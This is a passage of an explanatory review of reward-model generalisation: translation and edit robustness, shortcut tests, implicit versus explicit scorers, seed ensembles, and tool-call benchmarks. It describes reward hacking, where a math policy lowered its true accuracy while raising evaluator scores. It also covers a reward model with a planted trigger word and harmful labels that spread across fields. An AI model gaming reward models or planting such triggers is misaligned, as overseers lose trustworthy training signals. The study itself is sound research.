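| Wrong labels | The scorer agrees with the original labellers but not with careful checks of the facts. The errors also appear on familiar prompts, and more labels from the same process do not remove them. |

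## Experiments that change the prompts and responses

Experimenters can test some of these causes by changing one property of the input and holding the rest fixed. They usually start with labelled pairs of answers, alter the prompts or the answers, and measure how often the reward model still ranks the pairs correctly.

### Translated prompts and answers

In 2023, LeVine and colleagues used translation to separate prompt shift from response shift. They tested one small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, trained partly on human comparisons of English summaries. They machine-translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

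| Prompt (source text) | Answers (summaries) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2 points, and translating the answers lowered it by 6.6. Some of the loss on translated answers may come from the translation software, which can blur the difference that made one summary better than the other.

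To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, with increasing probability. When they altered the answers slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With heavier changes, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on the original answers. The translated answers behaved like answers with about 15% of their words altered, which is in the overconfident range.

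The reward model is well calibrated on heavily garbled text because its confidence is low and its accuracy is at chance level. This doesn't show skill, since a model that scored every answer alike would also be well calibrated. LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that the original labels may no longer hold for such text, because neither of two nearly random strings of words is a better summary than the other. The model's overconfidence on slightly altered text matters more in practice, because a developer who relies on its confidence gets no warning of its errors.

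Garbling the prompts lowered accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected, even when the source texts were completely random. Random text contains no information about which summary is faithful to the original, so any accuracy above 50% must come from the summaries alone. People do prefer clear writing, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but a reward model that works this way would also give a high score to a clear summary of the wrong article.

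### A detector that depends on the offset

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the scores alone. They adapted the energy score, a measure from research on classifiers:

S = −log(e^(r1) + e^(r2))

Here r1 and r2 are the scores of the two answers to a prompt. If both are low, S is high, and the detector flags the pair as unfamiliar.

The trouble is the prompt-level offset, which pairwise training leaves free. Adding C(x) to both scores gives

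−log(e^(r1 + C) + e^(r2 + C)) = −log(e^C · (e^(r1) + e^(r2))) = S − C

The energy score therefore changes by the same amount as the offset. Suppose one reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, and another gives them −1 and −2. Both predict that 73% of people would choose the first answer, and both have the same training loss. Their energy scores are −2.31 and 0.69, so a detector with its threshold at zero would flag the pair under one model but not the other.

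A little more algebra shows which part of the energy score the data determine:

S = −(r1 + r2)/2 − log(2 cosh((r1 − r2)/2))

Preference pairs constrain the last term, which depends only on the gap between the two scores, but not the first term, which is the average of the scores. The average output of an ordinary classifier is likewise unconstrained, because its probabilities also depend only on differences between outputs.

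The detector nevertheless partly worked. The probability that a random unfamiliar pair got a higher energy score than a random familiar one (50% by chance) was 63.1% for translated prompts, 72.8% for translated answers and 77.1% when both were translated. In the random-word tests, the energy score also did better than the model's confidence. Confidence depends only on the gap, so the improvement must have come from the average level. The level was therefore useful in this network, although no comparison had tested it. Another training run with the same pairwise accuracy might not behave the same way, so a developer would have to check the detector again for every new reward model.

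### Training on one task and testing on another

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested 69 changes that, unlike translation, alter the task itself. They trained reward models on one dataset to recognise which of two responses follows an instruction better, then tested them on another. Large changes of topic often did little harm. For example, after training only on Python programming tasks, their largest model, LLaMA-30B, chose the better answer to questions about American history 84% of the time.

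Other shifts separated properties that had gone together in training, and these caused far more errors. In one, the better answer is always the shorter one in the training data and always the longer one in the test data. This tests whether the reward model has learned to score length. In another, the training data contains ordinary instructions and exam questions, and the test instructions mention a bribe. A simplified example asks for an animal that barks, forbids capital letters, and offers $100 for an answer in capitals. This tests whether the model scores answers on how well they follow the instruction or on how closely they resemble those of a person who would take the money. The trained models often scored the disobedient answer higher.

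The length test is ambiguous because its data don't separate quality from brevity. The bribe test is ambiguous for a different reason. It enters the unconstrained region, since ordinary instructions don't come with an offer of money for disobeying them.

Clymer and colleagues selected 15 of the 69 shifts for a benchmark. They chose varied shifts on which standard fine-tuning had transferred badly, so results on the benchmark don't estimate how often reward models fail in general. They then compared seven techniques. The best one uses a direction in the language model's internal activations to make its judgments, but its accuracy was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts. Standard fine-tuning was more accurate on familiar data (94% versus 86%) but transferred less well.

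Limited ability explains few of these failures. When Clymer and colleagues also trained the models on up to 650 examples from the test task itself (or from a version of it without giveaway cues), accuracy came close to 100% on most tasks.

Clymer and colleagues found a pattern in the errors by comparing the reward models with a simple rule, which picks the response that is more predictable to the original language model. Across the shifts, the rule's accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with the trained reward model's accuracy. LLaMA-30B's choice matched the rule's on 70% of test examples but was correct on only 66%.

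The models' reliance on predictability correlated only weakly (0.2) with how well predictability identified the better answer in training. A stronger correlation would be expected if they had learned it as a shortcut because the better answers in the training data were usually more predictable. Clymer and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may more easily pick up features that are common in pretraining text, though they describe their evidence as weak. If they are right, a developer can't find every shortcut by looking for correlations in the preference data, because some shortcuts come from pretraining. Using a larger model may not help either. Within the LLaMA family, larger models transferred better across changes of topic, but on average no better on the shifts designed to expose shortcuts.

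A reward model can also transfer a bad preference to new fields. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs from a single field, medicine or finance, with labels that favoured the harmful answer. It then tested them on fields absent from the training pairs, such as careers, law and sports. The model trained on medicine scored the harmful answer higher in 86% of the test pairs, and the one trained on finance did so in 95%. Bad labels in one field can therefore damage scores in many others, through the same ability that carried good judgments from Python to history.

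### Transfer between preference datasets

The shifts in GENIES are partly artificial, and ChatGPT wrote many of the answers. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured transfer between existing preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. In one case they trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The model ranked 79.3% of new HelpSteer3 pairs correctly, but only 61.0% of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. A model of the same size trained on the Anthropic data ranked 72.6% of the Anthropic pairs correctly.

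Averaged over all the transfers, a model trained on another dataset was 5.2 points less accurate than one trained on the target dataset. Le and colleagues mainly study the added effect of training a large model on labels produced by a smaller one. With the simplest method, this lowered accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by only another 1.15 points, so changing the dataset reduced accuracy more than using weaker labels did.

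Le and colleagues point out that the 5.2-point gap has no single cause, because the datasets differ in several ways at once. The preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in the Anthropic data. People labelled both datasets, while GPT-4 supplied the ratings for a third, UltraFeedback. If two groups of labellers have different preferences, no reward model can match both. Part of the gap may therefore come from disagreement between datasets rather than model error.

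### Two scorers trained on the same pairs

A different kind of experiment keeps the preference data fixed and changes the form of the scorer. Direct preference optimisation trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The resulting policy π still defines a score, known as the implicit reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π_ref is the model before this training and β is a constant. An answer gets a high implicit score if training has made it more probable. An explicit reward model, the kind described so far, calculates its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. The implicit score can't be shifted by an arbitrary amount for all answers to a prompt, because the policy's probabilities must add up to one.

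*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* compared implicit and explicit reward models using three language models. Each reward model was trained on one of three preference datasets and tested on that dataset and five others. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on data from the training dataset and in over 90% of those on the other datasets. Across five settings with shifted data, the implicit model's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and a maximum of 7%.

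Two further tests separated prompt shift from response shift. In the first, the scorers learned from summaries of Reddit posts and then ranked summaries of news articles, which the same people had labelled. In the second, the prompts stayed the same but Llama 3 models wrote new answers. The explicit scorer did better in both tests and was also more useful in training. After two rounds of training on new answers labelled by a scorer, a small policy won 13.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 when the scorer was explicit and 11.1% when it was implicit.

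One proposed explanation was that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, which is harder. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this on a graph puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, although the same network produced no correct solutions.

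Their own explanation concerns wording. Consider one training step on a pair of answers, with the internal representations held fixed. In an explicit model, the score of some other answer changes in proportion to

h(other) · (h(better) − h(worse))

where h is the representation of an answer and the dot is an inner product. Answers with the same meaning tend to have similar representations, so their scores rise together. In an implicit model the change also depends on which tokens the answers share. Raising the score of "Yes, I agree" can lower the score of "That matches my view".

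Razin and colleagues demonstrated the effect with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing answers as the preferred ones and four disagreeing answers as the rejected ones. Both explicit and implicit reward models learned to rank these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit models about 2% of the time. Chance is 50%, so training had reversed the implicit models' ranking of the paraphrases. The paraphrases lie in the unconstrained region, where the two kinds of model differed only because of their form.

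Implicit models are not always worse, however. The table gives average accuracies for six language models trained on UltraFeedback.

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, with answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit models were almost 10 points better on mathematics and code, fields the 2024 comparison left out. Razin and colleagues do not explain this advantage. When they trained on mathematics instead, both kinds of scorer reached 97% on new mathematics pairs but only 51% or 52% on chat and code, barely above chance. A ranking of scorers by robustness therefore applies only to the kind of shift on which they were tested.

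### Edits that should not matter

Many recent tests make small edits to prompts or responses that should leave the ranking of the responses unchanged. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied ten kinds of edit to preference pairs from an existing benchmark and tested 26 reward models. Five kinds change the prompt, for example by adding typos or an irrelevant web link. The other five change the responses, for example by replacing words with synonyms, adding Markdown formatting or translating the text.

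Their measure is more sensitive than accuracy. For each pair, they calculate the probability that the reward model assigns to the better answer before and after the edit. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. To check whether an effect could be due to chance, they randomly flip the signs of the drops many times and count how often the resulting effect is at least as large as the observed one.

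Zang and colleagues conclude that 21 of the 26 models did not stay reliable across both groups of edits. As in the 2023 translation experiment, changes to the answers did more damage than changes to the prompts. On chat pairs, 11 models became significantly less confident when the prompt contained typing errors, 20 when words in the answers were replaced with synonyms, and 22 when the answers were translated. The models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. However, a model can lose confidence and still rank a pair correctly, as when its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.85.

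Zang and colleagues then used each of ten of the reward models to train two policies, one on ordinary data and one on edited prompts and responses. GPT-5, instructed to ignore style, compared each pair of policies. Policies trained on edited data tended to do worse when their reward model had shown larger effect sizes, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Five of the ten reward models were low-risk and five were high-risk, and leaving out those in the middle makes a strong correlation easier to obtain. Still, the result suggests that these weaknesses carry over into training.

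*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for harmful edits by finding the words that most affect a score, having GPT-4o reword them, and repeating this until the ranking flips. It also adds stock phrases to the answers and studies a reward model with a hidden trigger word planted during training. The experiments use only pairs that the model ranked correctly before an edit and incorrectly after it. Accuracy on the edited pairs is therefore zero by construction, and the experiments show that such edits exist but not how common they are.

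The assumption that these edits preserve people's preferences is also questionable. In one example, the question is when the Declaration of Independence was signed. The response with the correct date gets a warning that it may be misleading, and the response with the wrong date gets a note that it is helpful and safe. A reader who didn't know the answer could reasonably change which response they prefer.

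The work then uses a sparse autoencoder to look for traces of the edits inside the reward models. This network converts internal activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, a classifier using the raw activations of one Skywork reward model distinguished reworded pairs from originals 50.9% of the time, about chance. With the sparse features, it succeeded 94.6% of the time. However, GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style.

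A small correction learned from the same features restored 81% of the rankings that stock phrases had flipped, but only 21% of those that rewording had flipped. This may be because a stock phrase triggers a single shortcut, while rewording combines many small ones. If so, developers could fix the weakness to stock phrases much more easily than the weakness to rewording.

A reward model that ignored the prompt would pass every test that edits only prompts, so tests also need to check that scores change when the prompt calls for a different response. *RMGAP* (2026) does this by taking four responses in different styles and writing a prompt to suit each one. For example, a formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a legal definition but not a request for a talk to teenagers. A model that ignored the prompt would favour the same response for all four prompts. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B,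 which is from the same family as the models in the instability experiments, averaged 70%, so it does use the prompt but still makes many mistakes when the right response depends on it.

### From pairs of answers to agents

These experiments give good evidence about shortcut features. If only the wording changes and the score changes with it, the wording must have affected the score. To learn why the reward model relies on such a feature, an experimenter also has to control the training data, as in the length test, where every better answer was shorter.

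The same experiments provide little evidence about the formal ambiguities that matter for agents, so a reward model could rank every pair correctly and still teach the travel agent to book the wrong London airport. The experiments compare answers to the same prompt, so any offset that depends only on the prompt cancels. No tool acts on the answers, so the dynamics cannot change, and the experiments don't add up scores over several steps.

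Robustness to small edits may be harmful in a reward model that scores agents. Changing a few characters seldom affects the quality of a chat answer, but in a tool call, changing "14 May" to "15 May" books the wrong flight, and replacing an airport code with the city's name may make the call fail. A useful experiment for agents would therefore include small edits that ought to change the score. It could also change a tool's reply, for instance from "payment accepted" to "payment declined", while keeping the agent's messages the same. If the agent still reports a completed booking, its score should fall sharply.

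## Experiments that train the same reward model repeatedly

Training a reward model repeatedly on the same preference pairs, changing only the random seed, is a fairly direct test of how much the pairs leave undetermined about what people prefer. The seed sets the starting values of any new weights and the order of the training examples. If the resulting models rank new answers differently, either the pairs did not determine the ranking or the training failed to learn it from them.

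Researchers call training underspecified when repeated runs produce models that do equally well on held-out familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes an earlier study by D'Amour and colleagues in which image and text models trained with different random seeds showed this pattern. Unlike partial identifiability, underspecification may disappear with more preference pairs or longer training.

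### Twenty-five models for each task

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement between reward models predicts their errors. They fine-tuned many copies of one pretrained model on comparisons of summaries, giving each copy a different random final layer and a different random half of the pairs. They labeled the pairs with another reward model, trained on all the human data, so that the correct answers were known. The rank correlation between the copies' disagreement on a pair and their error was 0.25 with 3 copies and only 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving suspected that the copies were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model.

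Eisenstein and colleagues tested this suspicion by repeating the pretraining as well. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. For two of the tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying in a helpful dialogue, they used preference pairs. For the third, judging whether a news summary is faithful to its article, they used labels on whether one text follows from another.

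The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. The smallest averaged 65.8% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and no task or size had a standard deviation above 1.2 points. Eisenstein and colleagues then had the models choose the best of 16 new answers to the same prompt. The table shows how often two models made the same choice, which would happen about 6% of the time by chance.

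| Task and model size | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time at every size, and larger models did not agree more often. The models were trained on identical preference pairs, so pretraining must have influenced how they generalized from those pairs to new answers.

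These percentages overstate the disagreement, because several of the 16 answers may be about equally good. The scores give a better idea of its size. An average Reddit summary scored 0.67 under the 3-billion-parameter models. The summary ranked highest of 16 by one model scored 2.45 under that model and 2.02 under models with other pretraining seeds, so about three quarters of the improvement remained under the other models. Some shortfall is inevitable, because picking the highest score favours answers that the model happens to overrate.

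Equal accuracy also doesn't show that the models agreed on familiar data, because two models can each be right about 70% of pairs and be wrong about different ones. Better evidence that the shift matters comes from reinforcement learning, during which the reward models stay fixed and only the policy's answers change. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, most of all when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for models with different pretraining seeds. The correlation may also have fallen because the policy began to write five very similar summaries, which would be harder to rank consistently.

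### Removing the offset

Bradley-Terry training lets each model choose its own prompt-level offset, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that removes this freedom:

η · (r(x, better) + r(x, worse))²

The term heavily penalises scores of 101.6 and 100.4, which sum to 202, but not scores of 0.6 and −0.6, which have the same gap of 1.2 but sum to zero. It therefore fixes the level of the scores without restricting the gap within any single pair. A small weight (η = 0.01) was enough to do this, but the models still disagreed.

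The control matters when someone compares or combines the scores themselves, as in the comparison between 2.45 and 2.02 above. The minimum or median of several models' scores is also meaningless if each model has its own zero. The control wasn't necessary for choosing among 16 answers or ranking five summaries, because offsets don't affect comparisons within one prompt. The term acts only on training prompts, so on a very different prompt the models' scores could again have different offsets.

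### Ten scoring heads on one network

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, dealt with the offset differently, by looking at score differences. They trained one reward model based on Gemma-2B and froze its network. They then added nine new scoring heads alongside the original one. A scoring head is the final layer that turns the network's 2,048 internal features into a score. They trained all ten heads on the same preference data and scored pairs from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. The variance of the ten scores for a single preferred answer averaged above 4.

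Offsets could explain that variance. But Banerjee and colleagues also subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score for each pair, which cancels any offset, and the differences still varied widely between heads. They conclude that the heads had learned different preferences.

The first half of this inference is sound, since heads that differed only by offsets would have had identical score differences. But the variance doesn't show that the heads ranked any answers differently. If three heads score one answer above another by 1, 3 and 5 points, the variance of those gaps is 4, yet all three prefer the same answer. If one head's scores are a positive multiple of another's, the two agree on every pair. Enough preference labels would also show which scale is right, because under the Bradley-Terry formula a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of people will choose the higher-scoring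 answer, while a gap of 5 predicts 99%. The share of pairs on which the heads prefer different answers would have been a more informative measure.

Short training may explain much of the variance. The heads were trained for 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, with an optimiser that typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. A weight could therefore move by about 0.02 in total. Random starting weights are commonly about that size in a layer this wide, so the final heads may still keep much of their random starting values. The original head also had earlier training that the nine new ones lacked.

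Training a head on a frozen network amounts to logistic regression, which has a single best solution as long as the pairs vary along every feature direction and no head can fit all the labels perfectly. Under those conditions, fully trained heads would agree whatever their seeds, so the variance that Banerjee and colleagues measured is weak evidence about how much the data leave undetermined. The shared network also biases the test toward agreement, because it hides any differences that separate pretraining or full fine-tuning would have produced. The pairs came from a standard benchmark, so the experiment provides little evidence about the answers a policy reaches in training, or about agents.

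Their disagreement measure seemed useful in training. They trained 80 small policies normally and 80 with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model wherever the heads disagreed. According to a larger reward model, 29% of the normally trained policies ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 5% of the others, though the two groups had about the same average score. But they multiplied the penalty by the heads' variance, so a variance of 4 makes it four times as strong. The second group may have done better partly because its policies changed less everywhere. Comparing it with policies trained under a uniformly stronger penalty would help to test this.

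Leftover starting values can also be used deliberately to estimate uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, includes ensembles of small heads with a penalty that ties each head to its own random start. Informative preference pairs outweigh the penalty and bring the heads closer together. Elsewhere the heads stay apart, so their disagreement can show where the data doesn't constrain the reward. In the comparison, the size of the underlying model and the choice of starting model mattered more than the method of estimating uncertainty.

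### What averaging removes

If separately trained models make different mistakes, their average score should be harder to exploit, because when one model scores an answer too highly, the rest usually will not. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models at a time and used them to pick the best of 64 Reddit summaries. A larger reward model, trained on the same pairs, compared each pick with an ordinary output of the policy.

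| Scorer (3 billion parameters each) | Win rate of the chosen summary |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five, same pretraining seed | 87.3% |
| Average of five, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The more varied ensemble helped more, which is consistent with Gleave and Irving's suspicion. Penalising disagreement, for example by subtracting the standard deviation or taking the lowest score, rarely did much better than taking the plain average. In reinforcement learning, ensembles with different pretraining seeds also gave the best results. With these ensembles, the larger reward model's score seldom fell while the training reward kept rising.

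Averaging did not remove every error. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data were lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly half the outputs were lists for three of the five reward models, and also for the ensemble. The labels gave no obvious reason to favour lists, which fits Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that some shortcut features come from pretraining. In the Reddit task, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and the policy trained with the ensemble doubled the length of its summaries.

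In the news task, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong, so the reward models may have scored faithfulness correctly while the developers needed more than faithfulness.

Using different general-purpose models as judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned to solve school mathematics problems with a reward from several evaluator models. Its true accuracy rose at first and later declined, while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising because the policy had found answers that all of them scored highly.

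### The arithmetic of shared errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which errors an ensemble can remove. They write a scorer's output as the true quality of an answer, plus an offset for the prompt, plus an error that depends on the answer. In the simplest case that error has two independent parts, a part c that all scorers share and a part u that is specific to each one. With J scorers whose offsets are equal:

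variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Adding scorers shrinks only u, the second part of the error, which varies between scorers. Disagreement also depends only on u, so scorers can agree almost perfectly while sharing a large error. They can also disagree strongly while their average is nearly right.

Picking the highest-scoring answer makes the shared part of the error more dangerous, because it favours answers whose error happens to be high. If the errors are normally distributed and the offsets are zero, the chosen answer's score on average exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v · ln K), where v is the variance of the error in the averaged score and K is the number of candidates. Let Var(c) and Var(u) both be 1.

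| Scorers | Candidates | Bound on the average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 16 | 2.58 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 2.35 |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | 3.72 |

Averaging five scorers achieves most of the reduction in overestimation that averaging can offer. A wider search more than cancels this reduction, even with an unlimited number of scorers. These results are upper limits, so the actual overestimates may be smaller.

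Afrin and Shihab also prove that a shared error can't be detected from the scorers' outputs alone. Suppose h(x, a) is any function that averages zero over the candidate answers a to a prompt x. Adding h to the true quality and subtracting it from every scorer's error leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, five reward models might give the travel agent's paid booking about 1.0 and the unpaid booking with the warm confirmation about 1.5. The unpaid booking might really be worth 1.5, or it might be worth 0 and every model overrates it by 1.5. The scores would be the same either way, and adding a sixth model with the same weakness wouldn't help determine which is true.

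The argument resembles the one for the prompt-level offset, but h can differ between answers to the same prompt and so change which one is best. It concerns the limits of what anyone can learn from the scores, whereas the theorems on partial identifiability concern preference labels. A record from the payment system would settle the booking case.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that a policy optimised for the average of n reward models approaches the results of one optimised for the true reward, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the training runs are independent and that their scores equal the true reward on average. Shared errors violate the second assumption. If most runs overrate lists, for example, the average converges to a reward that overrates lists. The paper leaves such systematic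 bias to future work.

The gains from averaging can be modest. Afrin and Shihab used five scorers to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems with checkable solutions. Choosing by their average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. This was 2.8 percentage points better than the average for a single scorer (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and more elaborate ways of combining the scores were not reliably better. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, solving only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the result may not carry over to stronger policies.

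Shared errors also make ensembles harder to evaluate, because a judge trained on the same pairs as the ensemble may have the same weaknesses and miss its errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues replaced the larger reward model they had used as a judge with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those pairs, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse. An unrelated judge can also make mistakes, and Afrin and Shihab show that treating a noisy judge as the truth makes its mistakes look like an error shared by all the scorers.

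### Which causes remain

Several possible causes can't explain why the 25 models chose different answers. Offsets cancel when answers to the same prompt are compared, and potential shaping only adds an offset when there is one response per prompt. No tool acted on the answers, so absorbed dynamics played no part. Wrong labels can produce an error that every run shares, but they can't by themselves make runs trained on the same labels differ.

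The remaining explanations for the disagreement are the unconstrained region and imperfect learning. Limited ability may contribute to both, because a model that cannot judge an answer must still give it a score. More data of the same kind would help to separate the two, because it should reduce only the disagreement from imperfect learning, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not vary the amount of preference data.

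Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, varied the base model instead of the seed. They trained reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model with the same preference pairs and settings. They then scored every word in the models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about achievement and independence, and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships. The original language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to words.

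With about 100,000 preference pairs, most of the difference between models based on Llama and Gemma disappeared. That part of the difference therefore came from a shortage of data, even though few preference datasets are likely to contain many one-word answers about the greatest thing ever. The same number of pairs did not close the gap between either of them and models based on Qwen. More pairs might eventually close that gap, so the result doesn't establish a permanent ambiguity.

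The experiment also shows why a developer shouldn't treat agreement between reward models as confirmation that they are right. Among the ten published reward models that Christian and colleagues examined, those built on Llama tended to favour one set of values and those built on Gemma the other. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a similar bias in judgments of whole answers. Reward models ranked the output of their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did, whatever preference data they had trained on. A company that checks its Llama-based reward model against four others from the same family could find that all five agree, while a panel of Gemma-based models could agree on a different answer.

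## Benchmarks of tool calls and agent trajectories

The experiments on repeated training used written answers such as summaries and chat replies. Since 2025, researchers have published benchmarks of agents' work, ranging from single tool calls to runs of more than 60 turns. Scorers, including some that do well on chat, make many mistakes on these benchmarks. It is harder to show that the change of setting causes the mistakes, because a test can be difficult even for a scorer trained on similar material.

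### One correct call and one wrong one

In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) introduced FC-RewardBench ("FC" stands for function calling, another name for tool calling). It contains 1,500 user requests, each with a list of available tools, a correct call and an incorrect one. The requests and correct calls come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use. To get the incorrect calls, the team gave the requests to 25 language models and kept one wrong output per request.

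The largest group of errors, 650 of the 1,500, is calls with a wrong parameter value. The paper's sample prompt includes one. A user wants a diabetes prediction for a lightly active person who weighs 150 pounds and is 5 feet 10 inches tall, and the tool takes height in inches.

```
Correct: diabetes_prediction(weight=150, height=70, activity_level="lightly active")
Wrong:   diabetes_prediction(weight=150, height=68, activity_level="lightly active")
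```

Both calls name the right tool and give every parameter a value of the right type. A scorer can tell them apart only by converting the height. In another pair, the wrong call sets the number of players to 5 instead of 6.

In September 2025, Agarwal and colleagues tested eight reward models that score highly on RewardBench, which covers chat, reasoning and safety. They also tested six LLM judges, all of which chose the correct tool call more than 80% of the time. Most of the reward models did worse, and their accuracy varied widely. The team then trained its own scalar reward models on 180,000 pairs of correct and incorrect calls, and the versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters beat every judge.

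Part of that advantage may come from having seen similar mistakes in training. According to the paper's lists of models, 1,088 of the benchmark's 1,500 wrong calls came from models that had also supplied wrong calls for the training data. The requests came from other datasets, but the typical mistakes were mostly the same. Almost half of the wrong calls came from a single model with only 500 million parameters, so the benchmark is a poor guide to the mistakes of a strong agent.

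Accuracy on these pairs helps predict how well a scorer selects outputs. Its correlation with the results of best-of-32 selection averaged 0.84 across several agents and benchmarks. When the largest of the new scorers chose among 32 outputs from a very small agent, the agent's average accuracy on five other tests rose from 39.5% to 64.4%.

Selection improved the performance of all five Qwen3 agents on multi-turn tasks but reduced that of all four xLAM-2 agents, one of which fell from 67% to 61.6%. The scorer may be less accurate on xLAM-2 outputs, which would be a response shift. However, Agarwal and colleagues selected from random samples and compared the result with each agent's most probable output, so the losses may have occurred because random samples are worse in long tasks.

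They also used the scorer to filter training data. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the 8,000 highest-scoring examples from a pool of 16,000, reached 62.5% on tool-use tests, compared with 61.0% when trained on the whole pool and 58.4% when trained on a random half. Prompt-level offsets could have made this filtering less reliable, but the scorer's training included the term that Eisenstein and colleagues used to remove them, which may have helped.

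### Harder calls and the effect of tool data

In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) considered these wrong calls too easy for strong scorers. Their own benchmark, TRBench-BFCL, has 2,983 pairs from 1,397 BFCL tasks, some of them multi-turn. The wrong responses come from seven strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives some of the scores from October 2025.

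| Scorer | Multi-turn tasks | All pairs | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward (scalar) | 61.2% | 71.2% | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (scalar) | 59.8% | 70.2% | 50% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (judge) | 41.0% | 64.2% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking before training on tool data (judge) | 33.5% | 57.6% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking after training on tool data (judge) | 52.1% | 71.9% | 25% |

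The scalar models scored higher than Claude 4 Sonnet, but on an easier test. Li and colleagues showed each pair to a judge twice, once in each order, and gave credit only if both verdicts were right, so a judge guessing at random would pass 25% of the time. A scalar model scores each response separately, so order has no effect and random guessing would pass 50% of the time.

A rough correction reverses the ranking. If Claude 4 Sonnet knew the answer for a share k of the pairs and guessed on the rest, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.642, so k is about 0.52. Its accuracy with each pair shown once would be k + (1 − k)/2, or about 76%, higher than either scalar model's. On the multi-turn tasks, the same calculation gives about 61%, about the same as the scalar models' accuracy.

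The last two rows show the effect of training on 30,000 pairs of tool responses. A program labelled these pairs by checking how many of each response's arguments matched a reference answer. Accuracy rose by 14.3 points for this model and by 7 to 10 points for three others. Some of the gain probably came from more consistent verdicts, since the test penalises a judge whose choice depends on the order of the responses. With the correction above, the gain would be nearer 10 points if each pair were shown only once. A comparison model trained on 30,000 chat pairs would have helped to show how much of the gain came from practice at judging and how much from familiarity with tools.

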